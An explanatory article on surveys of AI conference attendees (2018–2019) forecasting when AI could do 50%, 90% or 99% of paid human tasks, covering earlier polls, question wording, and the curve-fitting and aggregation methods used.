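# Surveys of AI conference attendees on transformative AI timelines, 2018 to 2019

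## What the conference surveys were and where they came from

In the summer of 2018, Ross Gruetzemacher, a doctoral student at Auburn University in Alabama, and two Auburn professors, David Paradice and Kang Bok Lee, asked people at three AI conferences when machines would be able to do most of the work that people now do for pay. About 160 people answered. *Forecasting extreme labor displacement* (2020) reported that the median forecast gave a 50% chance that AI systems would be able to do 90% of human tasks within 25 years, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do 99% within 50 years.

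The researchers asked about "transformative AI", which they defined as AI that changes society by replacing humans in at least half of economically useful work. They thought policy makers needed forecasts with dates to prepare for such systems. Earlier surveys had mostly asked about a single distant point, when machines match or beat people at nearly everything. The researchers expected large changes well before then, which could alter the course of later research, so they also asked about earlier stages.

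### The three meetings

Two of the conferences are mainstream. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the main venues for research on machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn their behaviour from data. The International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) is older and broader, covering planning, logic and language as well as learning. The two ran back to back in Stockholm in July 2018.

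The third was a different sort of gathering. The Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (the HLAI conference) met in Prague in August 2018 and drew over 500 people, according to GoodAI's *HLAI Conference*, a page by the Prague AI company that hosted it. Tarek Besold, its general chair, had put it together from three existing series:

- AGI, on artificial general intelligence, meaning systems with the breadth of a human mind;
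- BICA, on biologically inspired cognitive architectures, which are designs for whole minds modelled on the brain or on human thought;
- NeSy, on neural-symbolic systems, which join neural networks to explicit logical rules.

The AGI series aims to return AI research to the goal of building thinking machines. The Artificial General Intelligence Society (2018) wrote in its announcement of the Prague meeting that the founders of AI had pursued this goal, that most researchers had since turned to "narrow" systems for specific tasks, and that a return to the original goal was both necessary and feasible. People who travel to such a meeting probably think human-level AI is within reach, or at least worth working on now. But a specialist in neural-symbolic methods could attend without any view on the matter, and the Prague programme also had panels on investment and public policy. Still, the mix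 of attendees differed enough from Stockholm's that Gruetzemacher and colleagues treated the Prague attendees separately from what they called mainstream practitioners. GoodAI and SingularityNET, which develops a marketplace for AI services, also ran their own short online poll at the HLAI conference (the Prague poll).

### Dates, medians and samples

Surveys of this kind often ask each person for the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that some milestone will have arrived. Someone who answers 2030, 2045 and 2090 sees one chance in ten that the milestone arrives by 2030, an even chance that it arrives by 2045, and one chance in ten that it still hasn't arrived by 2090. The gap between the first and last dates is a rough measure of how unsure the person is.

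Researchers usually summarize a group's answers with the median, the middle answer when all are put in order. If the median 50% date is 2040, half of the respondents gave a 50% date of 2040 or earlier. Readers easily confuse this share of respondents with the 50% probability attached to each date. Those respondents are not necessarily confident that the milestone will arrive by 2040, since each gave only even odds of it arriving by the date they named.

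A survey that the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013 shows why the median is preferable to the mean. They asked four groups when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) gives 2040 as the median 50% date and 2081 as the mean. Respondents could pick any year up to 5000 but none in the past, so a few very late answers pulled the mean four decades past the median. Respondents could also tick "never", and Müller and Bostrom excluded those answers from both figures. For the 90% date, this removed 28 of 170 people, which makes the published median of 2075 somewhat earlier than it would have been had they been included.

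A survey's results depend at least as much on who answers as on how the answers are combined. The sampling frame is the list or group from which researchers draw the people they ask. An author-based survey draws from people who published in chosen journals or at chosen conferences, while an attendee survey draws from people who came to a meeting. An attendee survey therefore reaches students, engineers and executives who may never have published a paper, but it misses authors who stayed at home. Authors' names are public, but a researcher who approaches people in a conference hall may have no complete list of those present and so be unable to calculate an exact response rate.

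Self-selection can distort an attendee survey twice, because people first choose whether to go to the meeting and those present then choose whether to answer. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, 65% of the people they approached from two AGI meetings in Oxford replied, as did 49% of those from a conference on the philosophy of AI. The response rate was 29% among the hundred most cited authors in AI and 10% among members of the Greek AI association. Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted the meetings, and they attributed the higher rates to attendees knowing who was asking.

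AGI attendees supplied 72 of the 170 answers. Their median 50% date was 2040, the same as the overall figure, while the medians for the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. A combined median depends heavily on how many people from each meeting replied. The 2018 attendee survey has the same weakness because it pooled attendees of meetings in Prague and Stockholm.

### Earlier polls at meetings

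Surveys asking AI researchers when machines will match human intelligence go back at least to 1972. In June of that year Donald Michie, who directed machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, took a small group to the Villa Serbelloni on Lake Como to discuss the social implications of their work. Powell (2023), in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents*, found in the archives that Michie gave the participants two copies of a questionnaire, one for the first day and one for the last, presumably to see whether the discussions changed their minds. Michie asked them to estimate, on a scale from five to fifty years, how long it would take for machines to reach roughly adult human intelligence.

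Michie then gave the same questionnaire to sixty-seven British and American computer scientists who worked in or near machine intelligence. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, graphed the answers and wrote that there was no objective basis for such predictions yet and that one could only record "samples of subjective opinion". He did not explain how he had chosen the sixty-seven. *Michie Survey*, an entry in the AI Impacts research project's collection of AI forecasts, leaves open whether he ran the poll himself, but Powell's archival work largely removes that doubt.

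Müller and Bostrom read five points off the graph: 0 at five years, 1 at ten, 17 at twenty, 19 at fifty and 25 at more than fifty. They label these as percentages, but the numbers add up to 62, so they are almost certainly head-counts. If so, the median answer was fifty years, or 2022. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, noted that this was longer than the thirty to forty years typical of later surveys, and took it as evidence against the popular story that early AI researchers always promised success within twenty years. She cautioned that the scale was coarse, so a scientist who thought thirty-five years had to choose between twenty and fifty. She knew of no other survey about human-level AI in the three decades after this one.

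When the practice resumed, the answers varied greatly between audiences. In 2006 the organisers of AI@50, a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Dartmouth College, let the audience vote by wireless handset. The audience included many prominent researchers, including all the living participants of the 1956 workshop that gave the field its name, as well as graduate students and a few theoreticians. In one question, the organisers asked for the earliest date at which machines would simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who voted, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never". The results stayed unpublished until Müller and Bostrom obtained them from the organisers.

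Three years later, a much smaller group gave very different answers. At AGI-09, the 2009 conference in the AGI series, Seth Baum, Ben Goertzel and Ted Goertzel surveyed 21 attendees on paper and by name, with follow-up questions for each person. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) describes the survey for general readers, and *How long until human-level AI* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports the full study. One milestone was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in written conversation. The median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of passing it were 2020, 2040 and 2075, according to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*. The median dates for a 50% chance of reaching two other milestones were 2030 for passing a school exam for nine-year-olds and 2045 for doing research worthy of a Nobel Prize.

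Some participants asked which version of the Turing test the researchers had in mind, and were told to think of an hour's conversation rather than five minutes, since a simple chatbot might pass the shorter one. The participants were well informed. All but four were active in AI research, though six were still doctoral students and one was a patent attorney. AI Impacts judges that people at such a conference are probably highly selected for optimism about the date, which seems right given what the series exists to promote. The AI@50 question asked about a harder milestone, so the difference in audience cannot explain the whole gap between the two meetings. But wording alone seems unlikely to explain it either, since the median answer in this survey was 2040, while four in five people at AI@50 said "more than 50 years" or "never".

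A poll at a broader meeting fell in between. In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom handed out an anonymous form at the Winter Intelligence Conference and got 35 back, a response rate of 41%. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) gives median dates for human-level machine intelligence of 2028 for a 10% chance, 2050 for 50% and 2150 for 90%. The poll was described as "a small study of a self selected group" when the results were announced.

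The same year, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel ran a simpler survey of people who had attended AGI-11. They emailed two questions after the conference and received sixty replies, out of more than 200 registrations. Mills reports in *AGI-11 survey* that nearly half of the sixty expected artificial general intelligence before 2030 and nearly 90% before 2100. The first question let each person answer for AGI "however I define it" and offered five options, the last being "never". The answers therefore don't show when respondents thought the chance of AGI would reach 10% or 90%, and two people who chose the same option may have meant quite different things by AGI. Several respondents used the comment field to complain about the options. Because replies amounted to less than a third of registrations, the result is best read as the view of the more engaged part of an already committed audience.

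The 2018 attendee survey gave the same questionnaire to the AGI community and to attendees of a large machine-learning conference, which none of these polls had done. This is the main way its sample improved on theirs. There was also some continuity with them, since Goertzel, who had helped run both AGI polls, chaired the AGI part of the Prague meeting.

### From preprint to journal article

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee posted their results as a preprint in January 2019 and revised it in July. The survey then became part of Gruetzemacher's doctoral thesis, for which he travelled to more than 25 AI conferences in 12 countries, according to *Ross Gruetzemacher*, his profile at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher (2020) discussed the survey alongside interviews, an analysis of publication data and the Delphi technique,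 in which experts revise their judgments over several rounds after seeing one another's. He concluded that no single technique was enough for a technology this complex and that forecasters should combine expert judgment with statistics and scenarios.

The journal version appeared in December 2020 in *Technological Forecasting and Social Change*, which had also published the AGI-09 study. It kept the preprint's headline medians of 25 and 50 years but changed "AI experts" to "practitioners", a more modest term that better suits a sample of conference attendees. Gruetzemacher and his co-authors also now addressed their conclusion to researchers who study the future of work. The article's abstract adds that the median forecast gave a 10% chance of 90% of human tasks being automated within 10 years, and the same chance of 99% being automated within 15. In the preprint, the choice of conference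 made a statistically significant difference to every forecast, whereas in the article attendees of all three conferences had similar expectations for the current decade and the Prague group differed only on the more extreme scenarios.

The year 2019 is therefore when this work was published, not when a second survey took place. The only 2019 entry in AI Impacts' table of timeline surveys is a survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, with 296 respondents and a response rate of 20%. Its sample came from researchers who had published in 2018 at ICML and at NIPS, another large machine-learning conference, so it is an author-based survey.

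## The milestone: what share of paid human tasks AI can do

Six of the eight main questions in the 2018 attendee survey are based on human tasks, which Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee defined as "all unique tasks that humans are currently paid to do". A job consists of many such tasks, so AI can take over part of a job without taking over all of it. They gave the example that AI systems might be unable to replace a lawyer entirely but still be able to do 50% of the tasks a lawyer typically performs.

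The researchers asked when it would be feasible for AI to do tasks at or above the level of a typical human, so a task can count before employers adopt AI for it. If a system can draft a standard will as well as a typical lawyer, the task counts even if every law firm still has people doing it. The researchers set no condition on cost, so on a literal reading the task would also count if the system cost ten times as much as the lawyer. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), which reports a 2023 survey of published researchers, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues called a task feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could implement it in less than a year if it chose to. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee report no such rule, so attendees probably had to decide for themselves how much further engineering "feasible" allowed.

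The survey questions also don't match the researchers' definition of transformative AI. The definition concerns the replacement of people, but the questions covered only what AI would be able to do. The journal version made the mismatch worse by renaming the scenarios "extreme labor displacement", and one of the highlights that Gruetzemacher and colleagues published with it gives a forecast for "90% labor displacement". People may go on doing work that machines could do, so actual displacement could come much later than the forecast dates.

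The questionnaire didn't use the term "transformative AI" or any term for general AI, such as "AGI". The researchers don't explain why, but they wrote that their definition of transformative AI was ambiguous enough to make forecasting difficult, and that they asked about several scenarios to counter this. "AGI" would have been no clearer, as the AGI-11 poll had shown. It is also the preferred term of one community in the 2018 sample, and some machine-learning researchers in Stockholm might have reacted to the label instead of the question.

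### Five scenarios

The researchers first asked what share of human tasks AI could do now, in five years and in ten. They then asked respondents to forecast five scenarios. In three, AI systems can collectively do 50%, 90% or 99% of human tasks. In the other two, a single system can do 90% or 99%. Each page covered one percentage, in increasing order, so respondents saw the collective and single-system versions of a question together.

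The researchers call the collective scenarios "narrow" and the single-system ones "broadly capable". They define a narrow system as one built for a particular task or class of tasks, and a broadly capable system as a single algorithm that people can use for a wide variety of tasks. A hospital using narrow systems might have one for reading scans, another for booking appointments and another for writing letters.

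The word "narrow" fits the questions imperfectly, because respondents were to say when AI systems would collectively be able to do the tasks, and the wording doesn't require each system to be narrow. A single system that can do 90% of human tasks would also satisfy the collective 90% scenario. A consistent respondent therefore cannot put the collective version later than the single-system version at the same percentage, or put 50% later than 90% within either version. But they could put a single system at 90% before or after a collection of systems at 99%, depending on whether they think it is harder to combine many abilities in one system or to automate the last tasks.

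The collective scenarios resemble what K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, calls comprehensive AI services. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) notes that studies of very advanced AI had typically imagined a system that acts as the mind of a rational agent with goals. Drexler started instead from how people produce AI systems, through research and development, and from what the systems do, which is provide services by performing tasks. His slides from the same month, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), argue that AI systems already perform tasks and will automate human tasks more widely, including the tasks that make up research and development. Technology then begins to improve technology, which leads to services that cover practically everything, including the development of new services. Together, these services do the work that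 others had expected of one general intelligence.

Drexler's report came out in January 2019, after the survey had closed, but Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee wrote that they had meant some scenarios to resemble his model and others to be closer to AGI. Drexler had already been presenting his ideas by then. In a talk published as EA Global's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he distinguished general learning from universal competence, since a system might be able to learn any task without yet being able to do every task. The survey defines a broadly capable system by its competence, meaning what people can use it for. This leaves open how to treat a system that could learn 90% of human tasks but has so far learned only a few.

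Large language models are hard to classify as narrow or broad. In *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged four years later that his conceptual model fitted the current state of AI quite well, even though the technology had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated. A single language model is broad enough to write, translate and program, but companies also build many specialised services on top of one. Anyone checking the survey's scenarios would have to decide whether a hundred products that share a model count as one system or a hundred.

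The researchers did not ask about a broadly capable system at 50%. Their only explanation, in a footnote, is that they did not envision such a system being feasible for just half of human tasks. Presumably they thought that whatever let one system do half of all paid work would soon let it do much more. This isn't obvious, because a system that could do nearly all office work but no manual work might stay near 50% for years. Gruetzemacher may have reconsidered. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019), which Gruetzemacher wrote with Jess Whittlestone of Cambridge, gives 50%, 90% and 99% as examples of the share of tasks that a broadly capable system might cover. Because of the omission, nobody can compare respondents' expectations for the two kinds of system at 50%, the researchers' threshold for transformative AI.

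### A percentage of what?

"All unique tasks" suggests that each distinct task counts once. Weighting the tasks by hours can give a very different share. For example, an economy might have ten tasks and 100 hours of paid work a week. Driving takes 30 hours, nursing care 25 and cleaning 15. The other seven are office tasks: translation, bookkeeping, transcription and telephone enquiries take 5 hours each, drafting contracts takes 4, and writing advertisements and checking software take 3 each.

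Suppose AI can do all seven office tasks and none of the other three. It can then do 70% of the tasks, but those tasks take up only 30% of the hours. If office work pays twice as much per hour as the rest, the seven tasks account for 60 of every 130 dollars of wages, or about 46%. This AI has passed the 50% milestone by number of tasks, but it is far short by hours and just short by pay.

The count also depends on how finely the list divides the work. If it has separate entries for driving vans, buses, taxis, lorries and trains, the economy has fourteen tasks and AI can do half of them, even though neither the technology nor the work has changed.

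Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee do not say how to weight tasks. Their definition of transformative AI refers to half of economically useful work, which most readers would probably measure in hours or value, but the definition of human tasks suggests a simple count of tasks. Respondents probably relied on a general sense of how much of the economy AI could handle rather than counting anything, so two people with the same expectations about the technology could have given dates many years apart.

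The standard has a different problem for skilled work. A typical human can't perform surgery, so on a literal reading a very poor robot surgeon would meet the standard. Respondents almost certainly took "typical human" to mean a typical person who does the task for a living, but the wording doesn't specify this.

The question covers physical work, since people are paid to do it. Anyone who thought of AI as software and forgot about electricians and care workers would have given dates too early for the question as written. This matters more at higher percentages. AI might reach 50% of tasks by count while doing very little manual work, as in the ten-task example, but 99% leaves almost no room for exceptions. Physical tasks also vary a lot in difficulty. In 2023, Grace and colleagues found that AI researchers expected folding laundry to be feasible within ten years, but wiring a house was one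 of the few tasks, out of 39, that they expected to take longer.

The word "currently" limits the list to tasks that people were paid to do in 2018. Tasks that AI creates, such as correcting a chatbot's drafts, don't count unless someone was already doing them for pay. A fixed list helps because everyone forecasts the same thing, and new kinds of work can't make a milestone harder to reach. But it also makes the percentage a poor measure of how much work is left for people. If AI can do 90 of 100 old tasks, and 50 new tasks have appeared that only people can do, AI can do 90% of the original list but 60% of the tasks that then exist.

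Entrepreneurs found new uses for labour after earlier waves of automation, but Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that a rapid rise of AI could make it difficult to find new ones. They also acknowledge that it is unclear what creating new economically useful work would mean in a definition of transformative AI.

The last 1% probably includes some tasks that are hard to automate, such as unusual repairs in cramped old buildings, and others that need a person because customers or the law insist on one. Grace and colleagues told respondents to ignore aspects of a task for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted as a jury member. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee describe no such exclusion, so a respondent who believes that families will always want a human priest or childminder has to decide whether AI can do those tasks at all. If it can't, and such tasks make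 up more than 1% of the total, the 99% scenarios will never happen, however good the technology becomes.

The "never" answers fit this explanation. Fifteen people gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which the researchers took to mean "never". All fifteen gave such a date for both 99% scenarios, but only five did for narrow systems at 50%. Some of the fifteen may have had technical limits in mind, though.

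### How the author surveys worded it

The main surveys of published AI researchers use a stricter milestone, high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the 2016 survey, defines HLMI as the point at which machines, working without human help, can do every task better than people do and at lower cost. The survey team adapted this from Müller and Bostrom's definition and deliberately made it more demanding. They noted that less demanding definitions should, other things being equal, produce earlier dates.

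Even the survey's hardest scenario, a broadly capable system that can do 99% of paid human tasks, is easier to meet than HLMI in several respects. The system can leave 1% of tasks undone, only has to match a typical person, and need not be cheaper. However, the scenario requires a single system, and HLMI does not.

In late 2019 another team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, asked newly contacted authors about a milestone closer to the one the attendees had forecast. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), defines human-level machine intelligence as machines collectively being able to do almost all economically relevant tasks (more than 90%) "better than the median human paid to do that task". This is the nearest equivalent to narrow systems at 90%. It also avoids the problem with surgery, because it compares machines with the median surgeon rather than a typical member of the public.

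| Survey | How much work | Standard | Must machines be cheaper? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human | No |
| Author survey, 2016 | Every task | Better than human workers | Yes |
| 2018 attendee survey | 50%, 90% or 99% of tasks that people are currently paid to do | At or above the level of a typical human | No |
| Author survey, 2019, new respondents | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median person paid to do the task | No |
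| Author survey, 2023 | Every task, ignoring aspects where being human is itself an advantage | Better than human workers | Yes |

The looser 2019 wording did not produce clearly earlier dates than the 2016 wording, as it should have if respondents paid close attention to these differences. When Zhang and colleagues analysed both surveys in the same way, the aggregate date for a 50% chance was 2058 in the 2016 survey and 2060 in the 2019 survey. Opinion may have shifted towards later dates over those three years, hiding an effect of the wording. Among 49 people who answered the strict version both times, the aggregate date did move 14 years later, but the change was not statistically significant. Alternatively, many respondents may have imagined a machine about as capable as a person under either wording and made little allowance for the difference between "every" and "almost all". The 2018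 attendees had more reason to notice the percentages, because they answered for each one in turn.

### Tasks and jobs

Asking about jobs instead of tasks had a far larger effect. In 2016 most authors forecast HLMI, but a subset forecast the full automation of labour, when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports a 50% chance of AI reaching this standard for all tasks within about 45 years and for all occupations within 122 years. The forecasts for a 10% chance also differed, at 9 and 20 years.

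These two events should come at nearly the same time. An occupation is one complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should also beat them at every occupation, or come close. Yet the forecasts for the two events differ by 77 years, more than the 44 years between Asian and North American respondents' forecasts of HLMI in the same survey.

The gap persisted in later surveys. In 2022 the 50% date was 2060 for HLMI and 2164 for the full automation of labour. In 2023 the dates were 2047 and 2116, 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues note that the gap exceeded sixty years in all three surveys and say they don't know why. They suggest that respondents may see tasks and occupations as less closely connected than logic implies, or that other differences between the questions mattered. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would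 continue without major disruption. And before forecasting the full automation of labour, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation likely to be among the last automated.

The assumption about disruption seems too weak to explain the whole gap, since respondents would have to think a severe and lasting interruption quite likely. The sequence of occupations is a better explanation. Respondents who have just imagined the job that is hardest to automate may forecast when AI will do that job, while those who read "every task" may think of typical tasks and overlook the hardest ones. A survey could test this by asking half of the respondents about full automation without the preceding questions.

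Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee asked only about tasks, and the author surveys suggest that respondents would have given later dates for jobs. Their forecasts for 90% of tasks are not forecasts for 90% of jobs. If every job consisted of ten equal tasks and AI could do nine in each job, it could do 90% of all tasks but no complete job. Employers might still need far fewer people, because a smaller staff could do the remaining tasks.

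Recent labour market evidence supports this. Columbia SIPA (2026), a report from Columbia University's School of International and Public Affairs, concludes that AI so far seems to be changing tasks within jobs instead of eliminating entire jobs. It also cites 2025 research by Dominski and Lee, which found that greater exposure to AI was associated with reduced employment in the United States, particularly among younger and college-educated workers. So employment in an occupation can fall long before AI can do all of its tasks.

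### Half of all work as the threshold

The survey's definition of transformative AI treats 50% as the point at which AI has replaced people in "a large portion" of useful work. Other definitions at the time had no number. Holden Karnofsky's, from 2016, required a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, and Allan Dafoe's, from 2018, referred to radical changes in welfare, wealth or power. With a number, forecasters don't first have to agree on what "radical" means. But when Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone compared these definitions in 2019, they described the 50% figure as only a lower bound.

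They proposed to distinguish levels of transformation instead, two in the 2019 paper and three in the final version, Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The transformative potential of artificial intelligence*. Common to all three is change that is practically irreversible. The levels differ in how much of society the change reaches and how large it is:

- Narrowly transformative AI could irreversibly change one domain, as nuclear weapons changed warfare.
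- Transformative AI could change most important aspects of life, as electricity and the internal combustion engine did. A widespread rise in productivity would be a key sign of it.
- Radically transformative AI could also radically change the measures of human progress and well-being, or reverse trends that people had thought permanent. Its precedents are the agricultural and industrial revolutions.

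Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone place systems that can do the majority of economically relevant tasks at the radical level, whether they come as many separate services or as a single human-level intelligence. On this scale, all five scenarios in the attendee survey belong at or near the top, including the one where narrow systems can do 50% of paid tasks. The threshold is therefore too high to capture AI that is only as important as electricity, or the cases at the narrow level. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone suggest that surveillance with existing AI could permanently change policing and privacy, and that swarms of armed drones could permanently change warfare. Either could happen with AI doing only a tiny share of paid tasks.

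Half of all work is easier to defend as a marker of radical change. Most people in 1750 worked on the land, and machines could probably now do well over half of the tasks they did for a living. But that change took more than two centuries, and the survey's definition has no time limit. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone judge how extreme a change is relative to the period in which it happens. If AI took over half of today's tasks in ten years, workers and governments would have far less time to adjust than if it took a hundred. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone also expected disagreement about where to place the most capable systems, since some people doubt that even human-level AI would by itself match the industrial revolution, and others expect effects of that size well before AI is fully general.

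In his 2020 thesis, Gruetzemacher dropped the 50% threshold and described transformative AI as AI with "great potential for societal transformation". This avoids an arbitrary cutoff, but forecasters would have to agree on what counts as "great" before they could predict when such AI will arrive.

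## What respondents forecast and how their answers were combined

Respondents first estimated the share of human tasks that AI could do at three dates. The median answers were 21.5% for 2018, 40% for five years later and 60% for ten years later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues rounded the first figure to 22% in the journal version.

On these medians, AI would pass the researchers' threshold for transformative AI, which was half of all work, sometime between 2023 and 2028. But the individual answers covered the entire range of possibilities, so the researchers concluded that the answers had minimal value for quantitative forecasting.

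The spread is hardest to excuse for 2018, because that question was about the present and people at the same conferences had seen much the same systems. They were probably counting tasks differently or setting different standards for "feasible", and those differences must have carried over into the answers for 2023 and 2028.

Most answers for the two earlier dates sat towards the low end of the scale, with a tail of high ones, while the answers for 2028 had the opposite shape. The researchers took this as suggesting "some sort of consensus toward transformative progress", but it is weak evidence of one because the scale stops at 100%. Once the median reaches 60%, answers can fall further below it than above it, so a general rise in the answers could reverse the tail without people agreeing any more than before.

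### The forecasts for the scenarios

For each of the five scenarios, respondents then estimated how many years it would take for the chance of it happening to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The table shows the main medians, with calendar years counted from 2018. The figures for 90% and 99% of tasks come from the journal version's abstract, which gives one number for each share of tasks and doesn't separate narrow systems from a broadly capable one.

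| Share of human tasks AI can do | Chance | Median answer, in years | Calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (narrow systems) | 10% | 5 | 2023 |
| 50% (narrow systems) | 50% | 10 | 2028 |
| 50% (narrow systems) | 90% | 28.5 | 2046–2047 |
| 90% | 10% | 10 | 2028 |
| 90% | 50% | 25 | 2043 |
| 99% | 10% | 15 | 2033 |
| 99% | 50% | 50 | 2068 |

At 50% probability, respondents' forecast for AI doing 90% of tasks was 15 years later than their forecast for half of all tasks, and their forecast for 99% was 25 years later still. They therefore seem to have expected the last tasks to be much harder than the rest. Their forecasts were earliest and least uncertain for narrow systems that could do the lower percentages of tasks.

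Even for the nearest scenario, the uncertainty is skewed toward later dates, and few respondents thought they could rule out a long delay. The median 10% date is five years before the median 50% date, and the median 90% date is 18.5 years after it.

In the preprint, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee concluded that people should assume continuing advances in AI "will have transformative societal impact by the end of the decade", which is a firmer statement than the forecasts support. The median respondent gave only a 50% chance that AI would be able to do half of human tasks by 2028, and AI may not be used for those tasks as soon as it can do them.

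The most important difference between the two versions is when they forecast a 10% chance of AI being able to do 99% of tasks. The article's abstract gives 15 years, while the preprint's table gives median answers of 25 years for narrow systems and 30 for a broadly capable one. The abstract doesn't explain the change, which moves the date from the 2040s to 2033. This matters because the article presents the early 10% dates as an interesting finding and urges researchers on the future of work to consider these "relatively high likelihoods" more carefully. With the preprint's figures, the case for urgency would depend on the 90% scenarios and be weaker for the 99% ones.

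### Fitting a curve to three answers

A respondent who gives only three dates, such as 5, 10 and 28.5 years, hasn't said how likely the milestone is to be reached within 15 years. The researchers therefore fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, using the same kind of curve and fitting rule that *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* used for the 2016 author survey.

The curve is the cumulative form of a gamma distribution, a standard description of waiting times. Its height F(t) is the probability that the event has happened by time t, which starts at 0% in year zero and climbs towards 100%. Two numbers determine the curve, a shape k and a scale θ, and the density at time t is proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ). When k is a whole number, the distribution gives the waiting time for k random steps, one after another, that take θ years each on average. With a shape of 3 and a scale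 of 5, for instance, it would describe waiting for three breakthroughs in sequence, each taking five years on average.

To fit the curve by least squares, a computer looks for the k and θ that make this sum as small as possible, where t₁₀, t₅₀ and t₉₀ are the dates the respondent gave:

(F(t₁₀) − 0.1)² + (F(t₅₀) − 0.5)² + (F(t₉₀) − 0.9)²

The median answers for narrow systems at 50% can stand in for one person's. A gamma curve with shape 2.5 and scale 4.6 reaches 10%, 50% and 90% at about 3.7, 10 and 21 years. The middle date is right, but the other two come too early, since the answers were 5 and 28.5. Keeping the shape and raising the scale to 4.9 stretches the curve and reduces the total error by about a quarter, but now the middle date is off as well:

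| Years from 2018 | Chance in the answers | Curve with scale 4.6 | Curve with scale 4.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 17.5% | 15.7% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 46.2% |
| 28.5 | 90% | 97% | 96% |
| Sum of squared errors (in squared percentage points) | | 106 | 82 |

No gamma curve can match all three answers. A gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can pass through two points but usually not a third. A curve that passes through 10% at five years and 50% at ten reaches 90% at about 17.6 years, almost eleven years before the 90% date in the answers.

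Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, examined how much this distorts forecasts in the 2023 author survey, where the analysts fitted the same curve in the same way. When the curve cannot fit all three points, least squares tends to fit two closely and miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance of an event within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%, reducing the chance that the event would take longer from one in ten to one in 5,000.

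This happens because least squares treats every error of five percentage points alike, although moving from 94% to 99% is a far larger change of belief than moving from 50% to 55%. Adamczewski recommends measuring error with log loss instead, which penalises mistakes near 0% and 100% more heavily. He also tried more flexible curves that pass through all three points.

Neither change made much difference to the combined forecast, probably because most of the individual fits were acceptable. The 2018 attendee survey had far fewer respondents, so a few bad fits could affect its combined forecast more. The fitting step is unlikely to have moved its 50% dates much, because a least-squares fit usually stays close to the middle answer, but the combined 10% and 90% dates are less reliable.

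A gamma curve can't represent some opinions. It always begins at zero, so it can't fit the view that AI could already do half of all tasks in 2018, which a few respondents evidently held. A researcher might also believe that current methods will either succeed within ten years or fail, in which case the next idea could take a century. That person's curve should rise, flatten and then rise again, but a gamma curve would smooth this into one long slope.

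### Combining the curves

Each respondent's curve gives a probability for any given year. The researchers took the median of these probabilities for each year and joined the medians into one aggregate forecast. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* used the mean instead.

Three invented respondents show the difference. Anna expects the milestone soon. Boris is confident that it will come in about twenty years. Clara thinks it could come early but suspects it will otherwise take centuries.

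| Years from now | Anna | Boris | Clara | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 5% | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| 20 | 70% | 50% | 25% | 50% | 48% |
| 30 | 85% | 90% | 28% | 85% | 68% |
| 50 | 95% | 99% | 32% | 95% | 75% |

The median is Clara's figure at ten years, Boris's at twenty and Anna's after that, so the aggregate as a whole matches no single respondent's forecast. The median reaches 50% at twenty years and the mean only slightly later, but they differ much more at high probabilities. The median passes 90% before year fifty, while the mean can't reach 90% until Clara's probability is at least 70%, and hers doesn't reach even 50% for 300 years.

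Averaging the dates gives another very different answer. If Anna's curve reaches 50% at 13 years, Boris's at 20 and Clara's at 300, the mean date is 111 years, which is far from all three. The median date is still 20 years.

That agreement is expected, because by any given year half of the curves have reached 50% exactly when half of the 50% dates have passed. Adamczewski found that the median of the probabilities and the median of the dates give the same curve. *Median Aggregation of Distribution Functions* (Hora and colleagues, 2013), which proposed the method, showed that this holds under certain conditions. The aggregate forecast therefore adds little to the simple median answers at 10%, 50% and 90%, and any difference at those points must come from the fitted curves or from a change in who is included. The aggregate is useful for the years between those points.

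The fitted curves may also explain part of the discrepancy over the 10% date for 99% of tasks. In the worked example, the first curve reduced the time to the 10% date by about a quarter, from 5 years to 3.7. If the article's 15 years came from fitted curves and the preprint's 25 and 30 from the raw answers, the article's figure would likely be lower, but a drop of 40% to 50% seems too large for curve fitting alone.

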